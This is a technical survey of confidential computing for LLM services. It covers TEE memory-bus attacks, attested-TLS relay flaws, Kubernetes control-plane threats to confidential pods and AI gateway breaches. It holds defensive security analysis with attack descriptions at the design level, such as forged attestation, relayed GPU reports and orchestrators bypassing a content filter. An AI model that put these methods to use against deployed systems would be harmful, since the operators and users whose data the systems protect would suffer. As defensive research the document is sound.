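Newer hardware has not solved the problem. AMD's Zen 5 can hide ciphertext from the hypervisor, which helps against an attacker who uses only software but not against a board attached to the memory bus. Intel told Chuang and colleagues that it can't change the memory encryption of existing processors through microcode. Intel's older SGX for personal computers varied the encryption with every write, but it protected at most 512 megabytes. Server versions protect up to a terabyte, and Intel gave up the stronger encryption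 to reach that size.

Both companies are consistent with their published threat models, but their marketing is less consistent with them. *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses*, a press article, points out that Intel, AMD and NVIDIA all recommend these technologies for servers at the edge of a network. Such servers are often in remote places, where physical access is a leading threat.

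### Borrowed GPU reports

Chuang and colleagues also passed NVIDIA's attestation check with a report from a GPU in a different computer. They combined it with a forged Intel report to break dstack, a toolkit for running containers in confidential VMs. In one demonstration, the user-facing part of an LLM service passed both the processor and GPU checks while running with no hardware protection.

This worked because nothing in the GPU's report tied it to a particular VM. A verifier can send a fresh random number and require the GPU to include it in the report, but an attacker can forward that number to a genuine GPU elsewhere and return that GPU's report.

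Joint attestation addresses this gap. *TDX+C-GPU EAR profile* (Kostal, 2026), a draft standard for Microsoft's Azure cloud, describes a check that ties the processor, the VM and the GPUs together before a key service releases any secrets. Intel (2026) offers a combined check for VMs with NVIDIA's H100 and B200 GPUs.

A combined check is still no more reliable than the processor's report. The VM's software collects the GPU's report, and the verifier trusts that software because of its measurement. If the attacker can forge the measurement, the software can submit a report from any GPU.

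Genuine GPUs can fail the check too. Google Cloud's *Confidential VM attestation* warns of a known fault that causes a mismatch in one of the GPU's measurements. A key service with a strict policy would then withhold the model's key from a healthy machine.

### Connections that end somewhere else

Even a genuine attestation report from the right software doesn't show who is at the other end of a network connection. *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026) notes that moving a service into a confidential VM protects its execution but doesn't determine where the TLS connection ends.

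Attested TLS is the usual solution. The server includes its attestation report in the TLS handshake, the opening exchange in which both sides agree on encryption keys. Miladinovic, Djukic and Oina, in *TLS and TEEs*, describe how their product, Cocos AI, does this and how an attacker could defeat it:

1. The user's software opens a connection and sends a nonce, a random number for one-time use. An attacker on the network forwards the nonce to the genuine VM.
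2. The VM creates a new key pair. It puts a hash of the public key and the nonce into its attestation report and sends the report back inside a certificate.
3. The attacker, who has somehow obtained the VM's new private key, uses it to complete the handshake with the user.
4. The user's software checks the signature, measurement, nonce and public key. Everything matches, and the user sends a prompt that the attacker can read.

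This is a relay attack. The nonce shows that the report is new, and the hash shows which key the VM created. Neither depends on this connection's secret, which the user agreed on with the attacker.

The worked example at the start of this report relied on the same kind of hash, which protects the customer as long as the guest's private key stays inside the guest.

#### Seven ways to tie a report to a connection

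In *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful*, Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues (2026) tested seven candidates for the value in an attestation report that is supposed to tie the report to the connection. They used ProVerif, a program that searches a mathematical model of a protocol for attacks.

| Value in the report | Where it appears |
|---|---|
| User's TLS nonce | Earlier design of Meta's Private Processing |
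| Separate attestation nonce | |
| Value that TLS derives early in the handshake | |
| Server's public key | |
| Attestation nonce and early TLS value | |
| Attestation nonce and public key | Cocos AI, Edgeless Systems' Contrast, a Confidential Computing Consortium project, Meta's updated design |
| Attestation nonce, early TLS value and public key | Draft internet standard |

None of the seven prevented relay attacks, but Sakurai considers some weaker than others. A report that contains only a nonce is weak because an attacker can attach it to their own key unless something else identifies the server. If the report includes the server's public key, the attacker has to steal the matching private key.

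The Cocos AI flaw, CVE-2026-33697, has a severity score of 7.5 out of 10. News reports often describe it as a diversion attack, a related problem that Sardar analysed in an earlier paper with Moustafa and Aura. In a diversion attack, two machines run identical software, and an attacker steers the user to the wrong one. All the checks pass because they identify the software, not the individual machine.

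#### How serious the relay attack is

Miladinovic and colleagues accept the finding but stress that the attacker must first extract a key from protected memory. Cocos AI creates a new key for every connection, so the attacker has little time. Anjuna, which sells confidential computing software, argues in *The Attested TLS Flaw Is Real* that the researchers broke one way of building a protocol, not the hardware or attestation itself.

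Both points are correct, but keys do leak. StackWarp recovered a private key from a confidential VM through software, and TEE.fail did so by tapping the memory. A key can also be easy to guess. Sardar and colleagues mention a flaw that made AMD's Zen 5 processors sometimes return poor random numbers while signalling success, although nobody has shown that it weakened any particular attested TLS product.

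An attacker who can read a VM's memory could usually take the prompt from it directly, without the relay. The relay matters most when the attacker can extract keys from one machine and wants to intercept traffic meant for other, well-guarded machines that run the same software.

Sardar and colleagues call attested TLS one of the weakest links in confidential computing, partly because it has a higher severity score than other known flaws. The scores are weak evidence for that ranking. AMD rates the worse BreakFAST flaw at 8.5, but Sardar and colleagues list it at 4.2 in their comparison. TEE.fail, which is among the most damaging attacks on the list, has no score.

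#### What the makers changed

The researchers first alerted a maker on October 7, 2025. Responses took between five months and a year:

| Maker or project | Response |
|---|---|
| Cocos AI | Published an advisory in March 2026 and two more, both critical, in August; plans a stronger tie between report and connection |
| Confidential Computing Consortium project | Declared vulnerable and closed in July 2026 |
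| Edgeless Systems' Contrast | Published an advisory in July 2026; versions before 1.16.0 are vulnerable |
| Privasys | Published advisories on September 3, 2026, and moved to a different method the next day |
| Meta's Private Processing | Updated its design, which Sardar and colleagues still considered vulnerable in September 2026 |

The version number for Contrast comes from OffSeq's *Contrast before 1.16.0 is susceptible to remote attestation relay attacks* (September 27, 2026). An earlier analysis by Sardar and colleagues still listed Contrast as vulnerable.

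OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-33697* (2026) says that no complete workaround exists for Cocos AI versions 0.4.0 to 0.8.2, and recommends current firmware and stricter attestation policies. One of the August advisories describes a simpler mistake, in which the software could accept a report on AMD machines whose key and nonce field was empty.

OffSeq's *CVE-2026-108268* (October 2026) lists a critical flaw in how a Privasys product validates the origin of data. Affected versions include those for Intel confidential VMs with GPUs.

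An outside audit can miss this kind of error. The security company Trail of Bits audited Meta's system and didn't find the relay attack, according to Miladinovic and colleagues, who add that the audit didn't use formal methods such as ProVerif.

#### Checking after the handshake

Sardar and colleagues recommend attestation after the handshake, when both sides already share secret session keys. The VM can then put a value derived from those keys into its report. A report from another connection wouldn't match, even if the attacker had stolen the server's certificate key.

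With this method, the user's software must not send a prompt until it has checked the attestation report. This adds an exchange of messages before the first prompt, but the software can repeat the check the same way later in a long session.

TLSLatch, the system in *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines*, adds a check of this kind without changing the application, its TLS library or its certificates. Its developers tested it on confidential VMs from the Chinese chip maker Hygon, not on AMD's or Intel's.

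To protect prompts from an intruder at an LLM service's gateway, the user's software must therefore also verify that the guest's attestation report belongs to the current connection.

### Knowing which software to expect

A measurement is useful to a customer only if the customer knows which program it identifies. If the provider supplies the expected value privately, the provider could give one customer the hash of a build that saves prompts.

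#### Public logs of approved builds

A transparency log makes it harder to hide a special build. It is a public list of approved measurements that allows additions but no changes. Apple keeps one for Private Cloud Compute, and its devices refuse servers whose measurements aren't in it, so anyone at Apple who wanted to run a special build against one user would have to publish that build's measurement.

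Logs of this kind usually use a hash tree. The log's operator hashes each entry, then repeatedly hashes the results in pairs until a single hash, the root, remains. Changing an old entry would change the root. A server can show that a build is among *N* entries by sending only about log₂ *N* hashes, or about 20 for a million entries.

The device must also confirm that its root matches the one everybody else sees. Otherwise, a dishonest operator could keep a second version of the log for a single victim. Independent parties can prevent this by recording and comparing the roots.

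A public log makes a bad build discoverable, but somebody still has to examine the software to find the problem. The log also can't detect a forged report, because an attacker with a stolen Intel signing key can copy an approved measurement from it.

The list of expected values can contain mistakes. In August 2026, Edgeless Systems disclosed a critical flaw in Contrast. The policies Contrast generated didn't detect every substitution of a container image.

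#### What the large clouds let customers check

ANSSI's objection to provider code inside confidential VMs applies to Microsoft, Amazon and Google. Eisoldt, Küchenmeister and colleagues (2025) surveyed the three providers' confidential VMs in *SoK* and concluded that all three keep control of critical parts of the trusted software.

The details differ. For VMs on AMD SEV-SNP, the survey found:

| | Microsoft Azure | AWS |
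|---|---|---|
| How the customer gets the hardware report | From a copy that Azure's software saves at startup | Directly from the hardware, at any time |
| Can the customer include a fresh nonce? | Not in the hardware report | Yes |
| Can the customer reproduce the firmware's measurement? | No, the source code is closed | Yes, the source code is open |
| Does anything measure the operating system? | Yes, a virtual security chip inside Azure's closed software | Not without trusting Amazon's hypervisor |

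On Azure, a Microsoft layer sits between the customer's operating system and the processor. Microsoft also offers a service that verifies attestation reports. It runs in its own protected program, but customers can check that program only against a hash that Microsoft supplies.

On AWS, the firmware's measurement is easy to verify but covers very little. AWS processes each customer's disk image with a closed tool before launch, and the customer can't export the result. Switching on secure boot, which is meant to allow only signed software to start, didn't change the measurement in the survey's test. A correct attestation report on AWS therefore shows that the right firmware started, but not which operating system or inference engine is running.

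On Google's cloud, the guest can obtain hardware reports directly. Phala, which develops dstack, uses Intel's TDX there to verify the firmware and the registers that record software loaded later, and a virtual security chip to verify the boot loader and kernel. Google's own certificate authority is the root of trust for the virtual chip, so verifying the boot loader and kernel depends on Google.

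The survey dates from March 2025, when Microsoft was already developing an open-source version of its layer, but ANSSI reached a similar assessment seven months later.

#### Customers of a hosted model

Most companies that use an LLM send text to a provider's interface and receive text back, without access to a VM. *From Models to Services* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 120 studies of such services, including 50 proposed defences, and found that customers can't, on their own, adopt any of the cryptographic or hardware protections against the provider. Even if the hardware is secure, the customer has nothing to check unless the provider sends an attestation report.

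Zhou and colleagues also distinguish confidentiality from what they call service integrity. A service has integrity if its outputs closely match those of the model the customer is paying for and the bill matches the published price for the tokens actually used. A provider or reseller could violate service integrity without reading anyone's prompts, for example by substituting a cheaper model.

Attestation can help here only if the evidence covers the model, but a launch measurement doesn't cover weights that the inference program loads later. The measured program would have to check the hash of the weights before loading them, and the customer would need to know the correct hash. That is feasible for an open model, but with a secret one the customer can at most confirm that the provider hasn't changed it since an earlier date.

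### Trusting the landlord but not the administrator

These attacks on the memory bus make it harder to justify the usual compromise of trusting a provider to secure the building but not to operate the hypervisor. Asad and colleagues, for example, have to trust the provider not to probe the memory bus, replace memory modules or use debugging ports.

The distinction makes sense for individual employees. A remote administrator can reach thousands of servers from a desk, but someone with an interposer has to enter a guarded building and open a particular machine unnoticed. A provider can also assign remote administration and physical access to different people.

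It makes less sense for the company as a whole, whose management controls both groups. De Meulemeester and colleagues list legal compulsion, rogue technicians and tampering during delivery among the ways an attacker could reach a server. Sardar and colleagues quote a statement by BSI, Germany's cybersecurity agency, that confidential computing alone can't satisfy the requirements of digital sovereignty.

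TEE.fail also weakens the argument that physical attacks take too much effort to scale. An attacker would need a thousand boards to read the memory of a thousand servers, but needs only one stolen key to forge attestation reports. That key can come from the attacker's own machine, so anyone can buy a suitable server, extract its key at home and pose as a data centre.

#### Lists of known machines

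A verifier can refuse reports from machines that no trusted organisation has registered. Every current server processor with confidential computing has a unique identifier, and several schemes use it or a similar credential:

| Scheme | Who confirms the machine | Processors | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMD's provider-specific signing key (VLEK) | AMD and the cloud provider | AMD | Meant for cloud providers, not other organisations |
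| Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsements | The machine's owner | Intel | Works only on Intel |
| TEE Anchor | The machine's owner | Intel, AMD, Arm | Still a prototype |
| Data Center Execution Assurance | The cloud provider, through a separate security chip or a virtual one | Tied to that chip | Slower, and attackers can target the chip |
| Proof of Cloud | An alliance of organisations | Several | Registration is laborious and needs a majority vote |

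In TEE Anchor, the owner of a machine signs a certificate that contains the processor's identifier. The verifier checks the attestation report as usual, then compares the identifier in the report or in the chip maker's certificate with the one in the owner's certificate. Sakurai, who works for a company that develops confidential computing products, measured about an extra five milliseconds per check. In the scheme based on a separate security chip, that chip's report alone takes 300 to 550 milliseconds. Proof of Cloud may require members to witness a machine's location in person.

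These lists stop the easiest version of TEE.fail, in which an attacker extracts a signing key from their own machine. Intel's certificate ties each signing key to one processor, so the extracted key belongs to a processor that isn't on the list. The lists also stop an attacker from diverting a connection to an unregistered machine that runs the same software.

A list of registered machines doesn't stop someone who opens one of them, takes its key and signs reports elsewhere until the owner notices and revokes the certificate. Sakurai explicitly excludes this case, as well as machines that were tampered with before delivery. Sakurai also claims that a list helps against relay attacks in general, but this assumes that keys leak only through physical attacks. A machine with an unpatched software flaw can leak its key without one.

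A list of identifiers also records only who claims a machine, not its location. If a cloud provider signs the list for its own servers, a customer who distrusts the provider's management gains little. Participants in the internet standards group that works on attested TLS have asked how a verifier would obtain the legitimate identifiers. An operator that buys its own servers can record their identifiers before installing them in a rented building. The building's owner then can't substitute other hardware undetected, but can still open the installed servers.

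An operator's key service has to enforce whichever list the operator chooses. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* argues that blockchain networks, where anyone with suitable hardware can join, need more than cloud attestation because the physical security of the hardware is brittle. An LLM operator, by contrast, can restrict its model keys to processors it knows, as long as nobody else can change the release policy.

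## Can a hostile orchestrator be limited to denial of service?

An operator can limit a hostile orchestrator to little more than denial of service, but only by giving each pod its own confidential VM and enforcing a strict policy inside it that rejects harmful commands. Running ordinary Kubernetes nodes as confidential VMs isn't enough.

A hostile orchestrator can attack the service without breaking any encryption, using the powers it needs for its normal work. It controls each pod's container image, start command, settings, secrets, host machine and network routes. Administrators also use it to open a shell inside a running container to diagnose faults. Anyone who takes over the cluster control plane, or steals a cluster administrator's credentials, can use these powers against the service.

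### Whole cluster, node or pod

An operator can put every machine of a cluster into confidential VMs, only the worker nodes, or each pod separately.

Edgeless Systems' Constellation covers the whole cluster, including the control-plane machines. The company's *Confidential Kubernetes* explains that a new node must pass attestation before it receives the keys to the cluster's network and storage. The customer can then verify the entire cluster through a single certificate. This keeps the cloud provider's staff out of the API server and etcd. But Kubernetes remains in the trusted base, according to the company's *Security benefits and threat model*. Attestation can verify the control plane's software but not the honesty of the person giving it commands.

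Google's Confidential GKE Nodes protect only the worker nodes. Google Cloud's *Encrypt workload data in-use with Confidential GKE Nodes* states that the feature doesn't change the security measures for the control plane. Customers can choose between SEV, SEV-SNP and TDX, but the general command-line option for enabling the feature defaults to SEV, which, unlike the other two, isn't designed to withstand a hostile hypervisor.

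Confidential Containers, an open-source project of the Cloud Native Computing Foundation, uses Kata Containers to start every pod in its own small confidential VM. According to Red Hat (2026), which sells a Kubernetes platform, this removes the host, the hypervisor and the cluster's operators from the trusted base. A service called Trustee checks each pod's attestation report before releasing keys or passwords.

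### Why a confidential node still takes outside orders

On a confidential node, the kubelet (the agent that starts containers) runs in encrypted memory but still takes instructions from the control plane outside. Edgeless Systems' *Confidential Kubernetes Security Analysis* concludes that a compromised control plane can therefore reach all data on the worker nodes. Edgeless sells an alternative, but the conclusion follows from how the kubelet works.

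Opening a shell shows how little the encryption matters here:

1. An administrator asks the API server for a shell in a pod, using the command `kubectl exec`.
2. The API server forwards the request to the kubelet on the pod's node.
3. The kubelet has the node's container software start the shell inside the pod's container.
4. The shell runs in the confidential VM, where the hardware decrypts memory for every program.

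The node's attestation report stays the same, because the software it measured at launch hasn't changed.

Schambach and colleagues built EnclaveX to address this problem. They point out that a Kubernetes administrator can enter a confidential VM this way and effectively act as root, with full control of its operating system. EnclaveX therefore releases keys to a particular application instead of to the whole VM. A module in the guest's kernel measures the application when it starts, and a separate service checks the result before sending the keys. The extra check added about 15 milliseconds to the 1.16 seconds needed to attest the VM and its GPU.

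The application still has to hold its keys in memory, and EnclaveX doesn't encrypt that memory against other programs in the same VM. Protecting the keys from a root user therefore depends on the guest's kernel, which has memory dumps disabled. Schambach and colleagues tested speed and attestation, but they report no attempt to extract the keys as a root user.

Confidential Containers can block shell access. CNCF's *Confidential Containers Self-assessment* describes a policy inside the guest that checks the host's requests and can reject malicious ones. But the default policy used to allow every request, and a work item in Red Hat's issue tracker warns that users could leave shell access enabled in production by accident. Red Hat has marked the change to a restrictive default as done, but an operator with an older version or a copied policy may still have the permissive one.

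### One attacker, seven attempts

Suppose a pod runs an inference engine with a company's private weights, and an attacker with stolen credentials that give full rights over the cluster tries seven attacks. The last column assumes a strict policy in the guest and a key service that the attacker can't control.

| Attempt | Plain Kubernetes | Confidential nodes | Confidential cluster | Confidential pods |
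|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read a secret | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds for secrets stored in Kubernetes; fails for keys that only attested pods receive |
| Swap the image | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds | Fails |
| Add a container to the pod | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds | Fails |
| Open a shell | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds | Fails |
| Change a launch setting | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds | Fails for a changed value; removing a setting may succeed |
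| Reroute traffic | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds | Yields only ciphertext if the sender checks attestation |
| Refuse to schedule the pod | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds |

The first three set-ups give the same results because this attacker issues valid commands, but they differ against other attackers. A cloud provider employee without cluster credentials can read everything on a plain cluster through the hypervisor. On a cluster with confidential nodes, that employee would have to go through the control plane, which the provider runs. Constellation also prevents the employee from getting in through the control plane.

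Swapping the container image works on a confidential node because the launch measurement covers the node's own software, and containers are loaded after that measurement is taken. If the key service checks only the node's measurement, it can't distinguish the genuine engine from the attacker's copy and will release the model key to either.

#### How a pod's policy reaches the attestation report

The policy travels through Kubernetes, so the attacker can edit it. Contrast makes such edits visible as follows, according to Edgeless Systems:

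1. The operator's tool writes a policy and attaches it to the pod's description. The policy contains checksums of the expected images and rules for commands from the host.
2. Kubernetes assigns the pod to a node, and the host starts a confidential VM for it. A hash of the document that contains the policy goes into a field of the VM's attestation report.
3. A program in the guest checks that the document it received matches this hash.
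4. The agent that manages containers in the guest applies the policy to each command it receives.

If the attacker loosens the policy, the hash changes and the key service can refuse to release the key.

Contrast's policy check doesn't stop the host from starting a pod's containers in any order, leaving some out, or dropping environment variables, which many programs use for their settings. If the engine relies on such a variable to switch on a content filter, the attacker can start the engine without the filter. The policy also doesn't check the contents of mounted volumes, including those that carry Kubernetes' own settings and secrets.

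Kyverno, a program in the control plane, can automatically fill in the settings for confidential pods (CNCF, 2026). But the control plane is untrusted, so CNCF tells application owners to use Kyverno only for convenience and still verify the images and the pod's description through attestation.

### How C8s tries to contain the control plane

Asad and colleagues designed C8s, published in April 2026, to work with managed services whose control plane the customer can't inspect. They claim that a malicious control plane can only deny service, for example by terminating pods or disrupting how programs find each other. C8s can place its boundary around a node or a pod, with pods as the default, and relies on three mechanisms.

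The first is a signed list of permitted images. An ordinary node has to run whatever the control plane sends. In C8s, a plugin on the node intercepts every container before it starts and rejects any whose image hash is not on the list. When each pod has its own VM, this check runs inside the VM. The operator can build a fixed list into the measured VM image, which gives the strongest guarantee but requires a new measurement for every change, or build in a customer's public key, so that the VM accepts any image the customer has signed.

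C8s also replaces the way Kubernetes identifies pods. A certificate service, which runs in its own confidential VM, gives a pod a certificate only after checking the pod's attestation report. Pods encrypt their traffic to each other and refuse connections from anything without a certificate. The control plane can still add a malicious program to a service's list of destinations, but the router can't complete a connection to it. Certificates last for hours, and a pod must pass the check again to renew one.

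C8s keeps model keys out of Kubernetes because the API server can read any secret stored there. The certificate service approves the release of a key only if the VM has an approved measurement and recent firmware, the image is on the signed list, and the rules for that key allow this combination. The customer's own key service then encrypts the key for the pod, so the certificate service passes on only ciphertext.

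The operator has to verify the certificate service by hand when installing it. Everything else in the cluster depends on that check.

#### Where the claim fails

The published software doesn't yet match the design. As of August 2026, the README for the C8s project listed several gaps that give a hostile control plane more than denial of service:

- The signed list covers image hashes only. It doesn't cover start commands, environment variables, mounted files or special privileges.
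- Until the operator enters the expected measurements, pods accept any attested peer, including an attacker's own confidential VM.
- Certificates don't record which measurement a pod had, and C8s doesn't yet enforce rules about which programs may talk to each other. The control plane can therefore redirect traffic from one approved program to another.
- Programs that run as root inside a pod can bypass the encrypted network.
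- The release of application secrets after attestation is still on the roadmap, as are encrypted volumes.
- The attestation of the certificate service doesn't cover the list of keys whose owners may change the image list.

The first gap alone refutes the claim for this version. Many images contain a shell or an interpreter such as Python's. A control plane that can change the start command can therefore make an approved image run the attacker's instructions without changing the image's hash. The planned key release wouldn't fix this by itself, because its three conditions cover the VM, the image and the key, but not the start command.

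Shells are also a problem because opening one adds a process to a container that is already running, so a check on new containers wouldn't catch it. Asad and colleagues don't include shells in their list of control-plane attacks. The guest policy in Confidential Containers addresses both problems, since it can cover commands as well as images.

Asad and colleagues deserve credit for publishing these gaps, most of which look like unfinished engineering. The claim is better read as a design goal than as a property of the current software.

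### What a study of container systems found

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing Trust Boundary Vulnerabilities in TEE Container Systems*, tested four systems that run unmodified programs on confidential hardware. They tested Confidential Containers and three systems for Intel's older SGX: Gramine, Occlum and Mystikos. The paper appeared at the software engineering conference FSE in 2026.

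Their testing tool has one part inside the protected container and another on the host. Each part sends unusual or malformed data across the boundary while the other watches how the system responds. The team let it run for two hours on each SGX system and 24 hours on Confidential Containers. They found twelve new bugs and obtained three CVEs, entries in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities. They also sorted the dangers into six attack vectors:

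| Attack vector | What the attacker does | Result for Confidential Containers |
|---|---|---|
| False system-call results | Gives a protected program wrong answers from the host's operating system | No new bug |
| Untrusted shared memory | Alters memory that protected programs use to communicate | No new bug |
| Resource exhaustion | Causes deadlocks or uses up resources | No new bug |
| Malicious device data | Sends false lengths or addresses while posing as a network card or disk | One CVE |
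| Replay of old files | Restores an old or half-written file | No new bug, but its storage doesn't detect replay |
| Orchestration | Misuses the control plane, the container software or the launch settings | Several weaknesses in the design |

Only the last vector concerns orchestration. The two numbered flaws in Confidential Containers come from the host:

- The CVE concerns a missing length check in the guest's network driver. A host that supplies a false length can make the driver access memory outside the intended area.
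- In the twelfth bug, the guest doesn't verify what the host mounts into it. The host can load an encrypted image and mount it in the guest, which decrypts it, and can then read and change the contents. Liu and colleagues cite a report of this problem in the project's own issue tracker from 2021.

Eight of the twelve bugs are in Occlum, so the total is weak evidence about Confidential Containers. The study's evidence on orchestration is mostly arguments about the design and flaws that others had reported earlier. The developers have since fixed, mitigated or publicly discussed the examples in the paper.

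#### Two leaders in one database

One of the arguments about orchestration challenges the claim that a hostile control plane can only deny service. Kubernetes can start a database as a numbered series of identical pods, in which pod 0 is the leader and the others copy its data. If the control plane starts two pods numbered 0, both act as leader and accept changes, and the two copies of the data diverge.

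Both pods run an approved image with approved settings in genuine confidential VMs. An image list would accept both, and a policy that checks each pod separately might too. The attacker has corrupted the data without reading anything or breaking into a VM. Inference engines mostly avoid this problem because they keep little permanent data, but a service that stores conversations or user accounts needs a database.

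The remedy is to count the copies outside the orchestrator. In EnclaveX, the attestation service keeps a separate policy for each VM and marks that policy as used, so a second VM can't take the same identity.

#### Commands that the host should never have

Liu and colleagues also describe an earlier attack by Valdez and colleagues on Confidential Containers, in which the attacker starts a malicious container in the same VM as the victim. The malicious container reads the memory of the victim's processes and copies it to the host. This attack, the third of the seven attempts in the table, shows that a permissive policy can expose a victim's memory to the host.

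One proposal for Confidential Containers would divide the commands between the host and the pod's owner. The host could still create and delete pods, but only the owner could run commands inside one. Liu and colleagues object that nobody has shown the host's remaining commands to be safe. One existing command lets the host set the guest's clock, and a guest with the wrong time might accept an expired certificate. This would matter for any design that relies on expiry to shut out old software.

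We can now narrow the "open" verdict on a control plane that swaps or reconnects programs. Confidential computing stops this attack only if a policy inside each pod's VM covers images, commands, settings, mounts and shell access, and other programs check which pod they are connecting to. Duplicate copies need a separate check.

### Pods that share a confidential VM

Running each pod in a separate VM uses extra memory, because each VM needs its own operating system. In *Implement Kubernetes Pod-Level Remote Attestation for Confidential Workloads on dstack*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured about 2,075 megabytes per idle pod with Confidential Containers. Asad and colleagues give a typical figure of a few hundred megabytes for C8s. Either amount is negligible for an inference engine with hundreds of gigabytes of weights, but it adds up for small programs such as routers.

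GPUs are a greater constraint, because in confidential mode a GPU belongs to one VM and pods in separate VMs can't take turns using it. Operators who want several small models to share a GPU therefore have a reason to put the boundary around the node rather than each pod. On managed clusters whose nodes can't start further VMs, each pod also needs a separate cloud VM, which adds tens of seconds to the pod's startup time.

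#### Separate attestation inside one VM

Yang and colleagues, who work at the electronics company OPPO and at Phala, propose a compromise called dstack-capsule. It runs many pods in one Intel TDX VM and still lets each prove its identity:

1. While the node starts, a trusted agent records its own configuration and public key in one of TDX's measurement registers.
2. Once the system's own privileged programs are running, the node switches permanently to a secure mode. It then stops extending that register and rejects any pod that asks for privileged access.
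3. When a pod requests an attestation report, the agent uses information from the kernel to determine which pod is asking.
4. The agent combines that pod's identifier with a hash of its full description, including commands and settings, and puts the result in the free field of the hardware's report.

Shell access, logs and similar functions are off by default, but a label on the pod can turn on shell access. The paper's list of what the hash covers doesn't include such labels. If the hash omits them, a hostile control plane could add the label without changing the report.

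The shared system needed 793 megabytes, and each extra idle pod added about 2 megabytes. A test VM with 64 gigabytes ran 86 idle pods and stopped there only because of a Kubernetes limit. The team estimates that Confidential Containers would fit about 30 on the same hardware. Pods started in 6.25 seconds on average, compared with 8.85 seconds.

With Confidential Containers, either Contrast's checksums or the signed images that CNCF recommends can restrict which containers run, and the attestation report can cover the policy that enforces this. Yang and colleagues say that Confidential Containers can't prove which container is running, which is true of the launch measurement because it doesn't include the image. The main advantage of dstack-capsule is that it uses less memory, but it isolates pods from each other less strongly.

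#### Container escapes

Pods in one VM share an operating system kernel. In a container escape attack, a program breaks out of its container and gains control of that shared system. Superuser explains that an attacker who reaches the machine's kernel can then explore other workloads and compromise the control plane.

GPU software adds to the risk. In July 2025, NVIDIA disclosed and fixed a flaw (CVE-2025-23266) in its Container Toolkit, which gives containers access to GPUs. The security company Wiz had found that a setup step took some of its settings from the container's image. That step runs outside the container with administrator rights, so a malicious image could make it run the attacker's code. NVIDIA rated the flaw's severity 9.0 out of 10.

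Running the whole node as a confidential VM wouldn't have contained this attack. The attacker would escape the container but remain inside the encrypted memory, where the other pods' prompts and weights are in plain text. The node would still pass attestation. Asad and colleagues acknowledge that pods on a confidential node can read each other's memory after a kernel exploit, just as on an ordinary node. They advise operators to put at most one customer on each confidential node.

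With a VM for each pod, the attacker would also have to break the hardware's isolation to reach another pod.

In dstack-capsule, the root user of a container has no special rights outside it, and each pod's disk has its own encryption key. These measures block some escapes and limit the damage from others, but an attacker who takes over the shared kernel can still read the memory of every pod in the VM. Yang and colleagues accept that a successful attack could spread further than with separate VMs.

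A signed image list helps against escapes that need a malicious image, but not against an attacker who takes over an approved program with a crafted request and breaks out from there.

### Delay, rollback and placement

C8s, EnclaveX and dstack-capsule exclude denial of service from their guarantees. A hostile orchestrator can shut the service down, but the operator would notice that immediately. Selective interference is harder to detect and can do more harm.

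For example, the orchestrator could starve one component and leave the rest running. If an LLM service sends replies through a separate filter and lets them pass when the filter doesn't respond, stopping the filter lets unfiltered replies reach users. The operator can prevent this by making the engine withhold replies until the filter responds. The attack then causes an outage, which is within the limits that C8s claims.

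The orchestrator can also delay updates. Suppose an operator orders a new version of the inference engine to fix a flaw, but the control plane keeps the old pods running. In C8s, the operator removes the old image from the signed list, and the old pods lose access to the network when their certificates expire. If certificates last six hours, an attacker has up to six hours to exploit the flaw. Shorter lifetimes leave less time for an attack, but pods fail sooner if the control plane interrupts the certificate service. By default, C8s runs only one copy of that service, and every restart creates a new root key, which forces all pods to register again.

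Rollback goes further than delay because it brings back a version the operator has already replaced. An old image is dangerous while it remains on the list, since it still passes every check. Outsiders can see the certificate service's current list and the previous one. Asad and colleagues plan a permanent public log, which would let anyone check whether an operator had reapproved an old version.

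A hostile host can also roll back data on disk. Confidential Containers can detect that someone has altered an encrypted disk but, according to Liu and colleagues, not that someone has replaced it with an older valid copy. A host could restore last week's copy and bring back a user account that the operator has since deleted. In Gramine and Occlum, the team found that an attacker could capture half-written files and restore them later. A settings file cut short in this way could lose the line that requires a password. A hash tree over the whole disk can detect old data if the guest keeps the latest root hash somewhere safe, but every write then requires several more updates, which slows the disk.

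Finally, the orchestrator chooses which machine each program runs on. With this ordinary power alone, it can put an attacker's program beside the victim's, as Kaiser warns, or send a pod to a server whose memory bus someone has tapped. In both cases, the attestation report still shows genuine hardware and approved software.

An operator can prevent some of this by renting whole machines and releasing keys only to processors in a list of known machines. Kaiser would also give each customer a separate control plane, which stops other customers' administrators from making these choices, though the customer's own administrator still could.

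## What if the gateway, the key service or the cloud account is taken over?

Confidential computing does little against an attacker who hijacks a program inside the protected VM, or who can edit the policy that decides which VMs get the keys. The operator can still limit the damage by keeping prompts encrypted until they are past the gateway and by preventing the cloud account's administrators from changing the key policy.

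### Three break-ins that Microsoft investigated

In August 2026, Microsoft described intrusions into three programs that companies run alongside their language models. LiteLLM is a gateway that forwards requests to model providers. RAGFlow finds passages in a company's documents and passes them to a model. Kestra runs automated workflows.

| Program | Likely entry | What the attackers took or could take | Purpose |
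|---|---|---|---|
| LiteLLM | Two flaws that together let an outsider run commands without logging in | Keys to model providers, the gateway's master key, its database password and its customers' access keys | Stealing credentials, keeping access and mining cryptocurrency |
| RAGFlow | The exposed web application, through a flaw that Microsoft couldn't identify | Provider keys that users entered after the break-in | Stealing credentials |
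| Kestra | A flaw that bypasses the login | Passwords and keys in the settings of other containers | Collecting secrets and mining cryptocurrency |

In the LiteLLM case, the attackers' code read the gateway's settings, found the database password there and used it to copy more keys. In RAGFlow, they altered the application to pass on each new provider key as a user entered it. Microsoft doesn't report that anyone stole prompts or weights, but a program that controls a gateway can normally read the prompts passing through it.

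The three cases show that some attackers go after the gateway's keys and computing power without touching the hypervisor. There are too few cases to show how common such attacks are, and Microsoft sells tools for detecting them.

### Why a confidential VM wouldn't have helped

The attackers' code ran inside the gateway, the document system or the workflow server. If those programs had been running in confidential VMs, the processor would have decrypted memory for the attackers' code as it does for the programs' own code.

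Attestation wouldn't have revealed the break-in either, because the launch measurement doesn't change when somebody later hijacks a program. Even if the key service requested a new report every hour, the measurement would stay the same.

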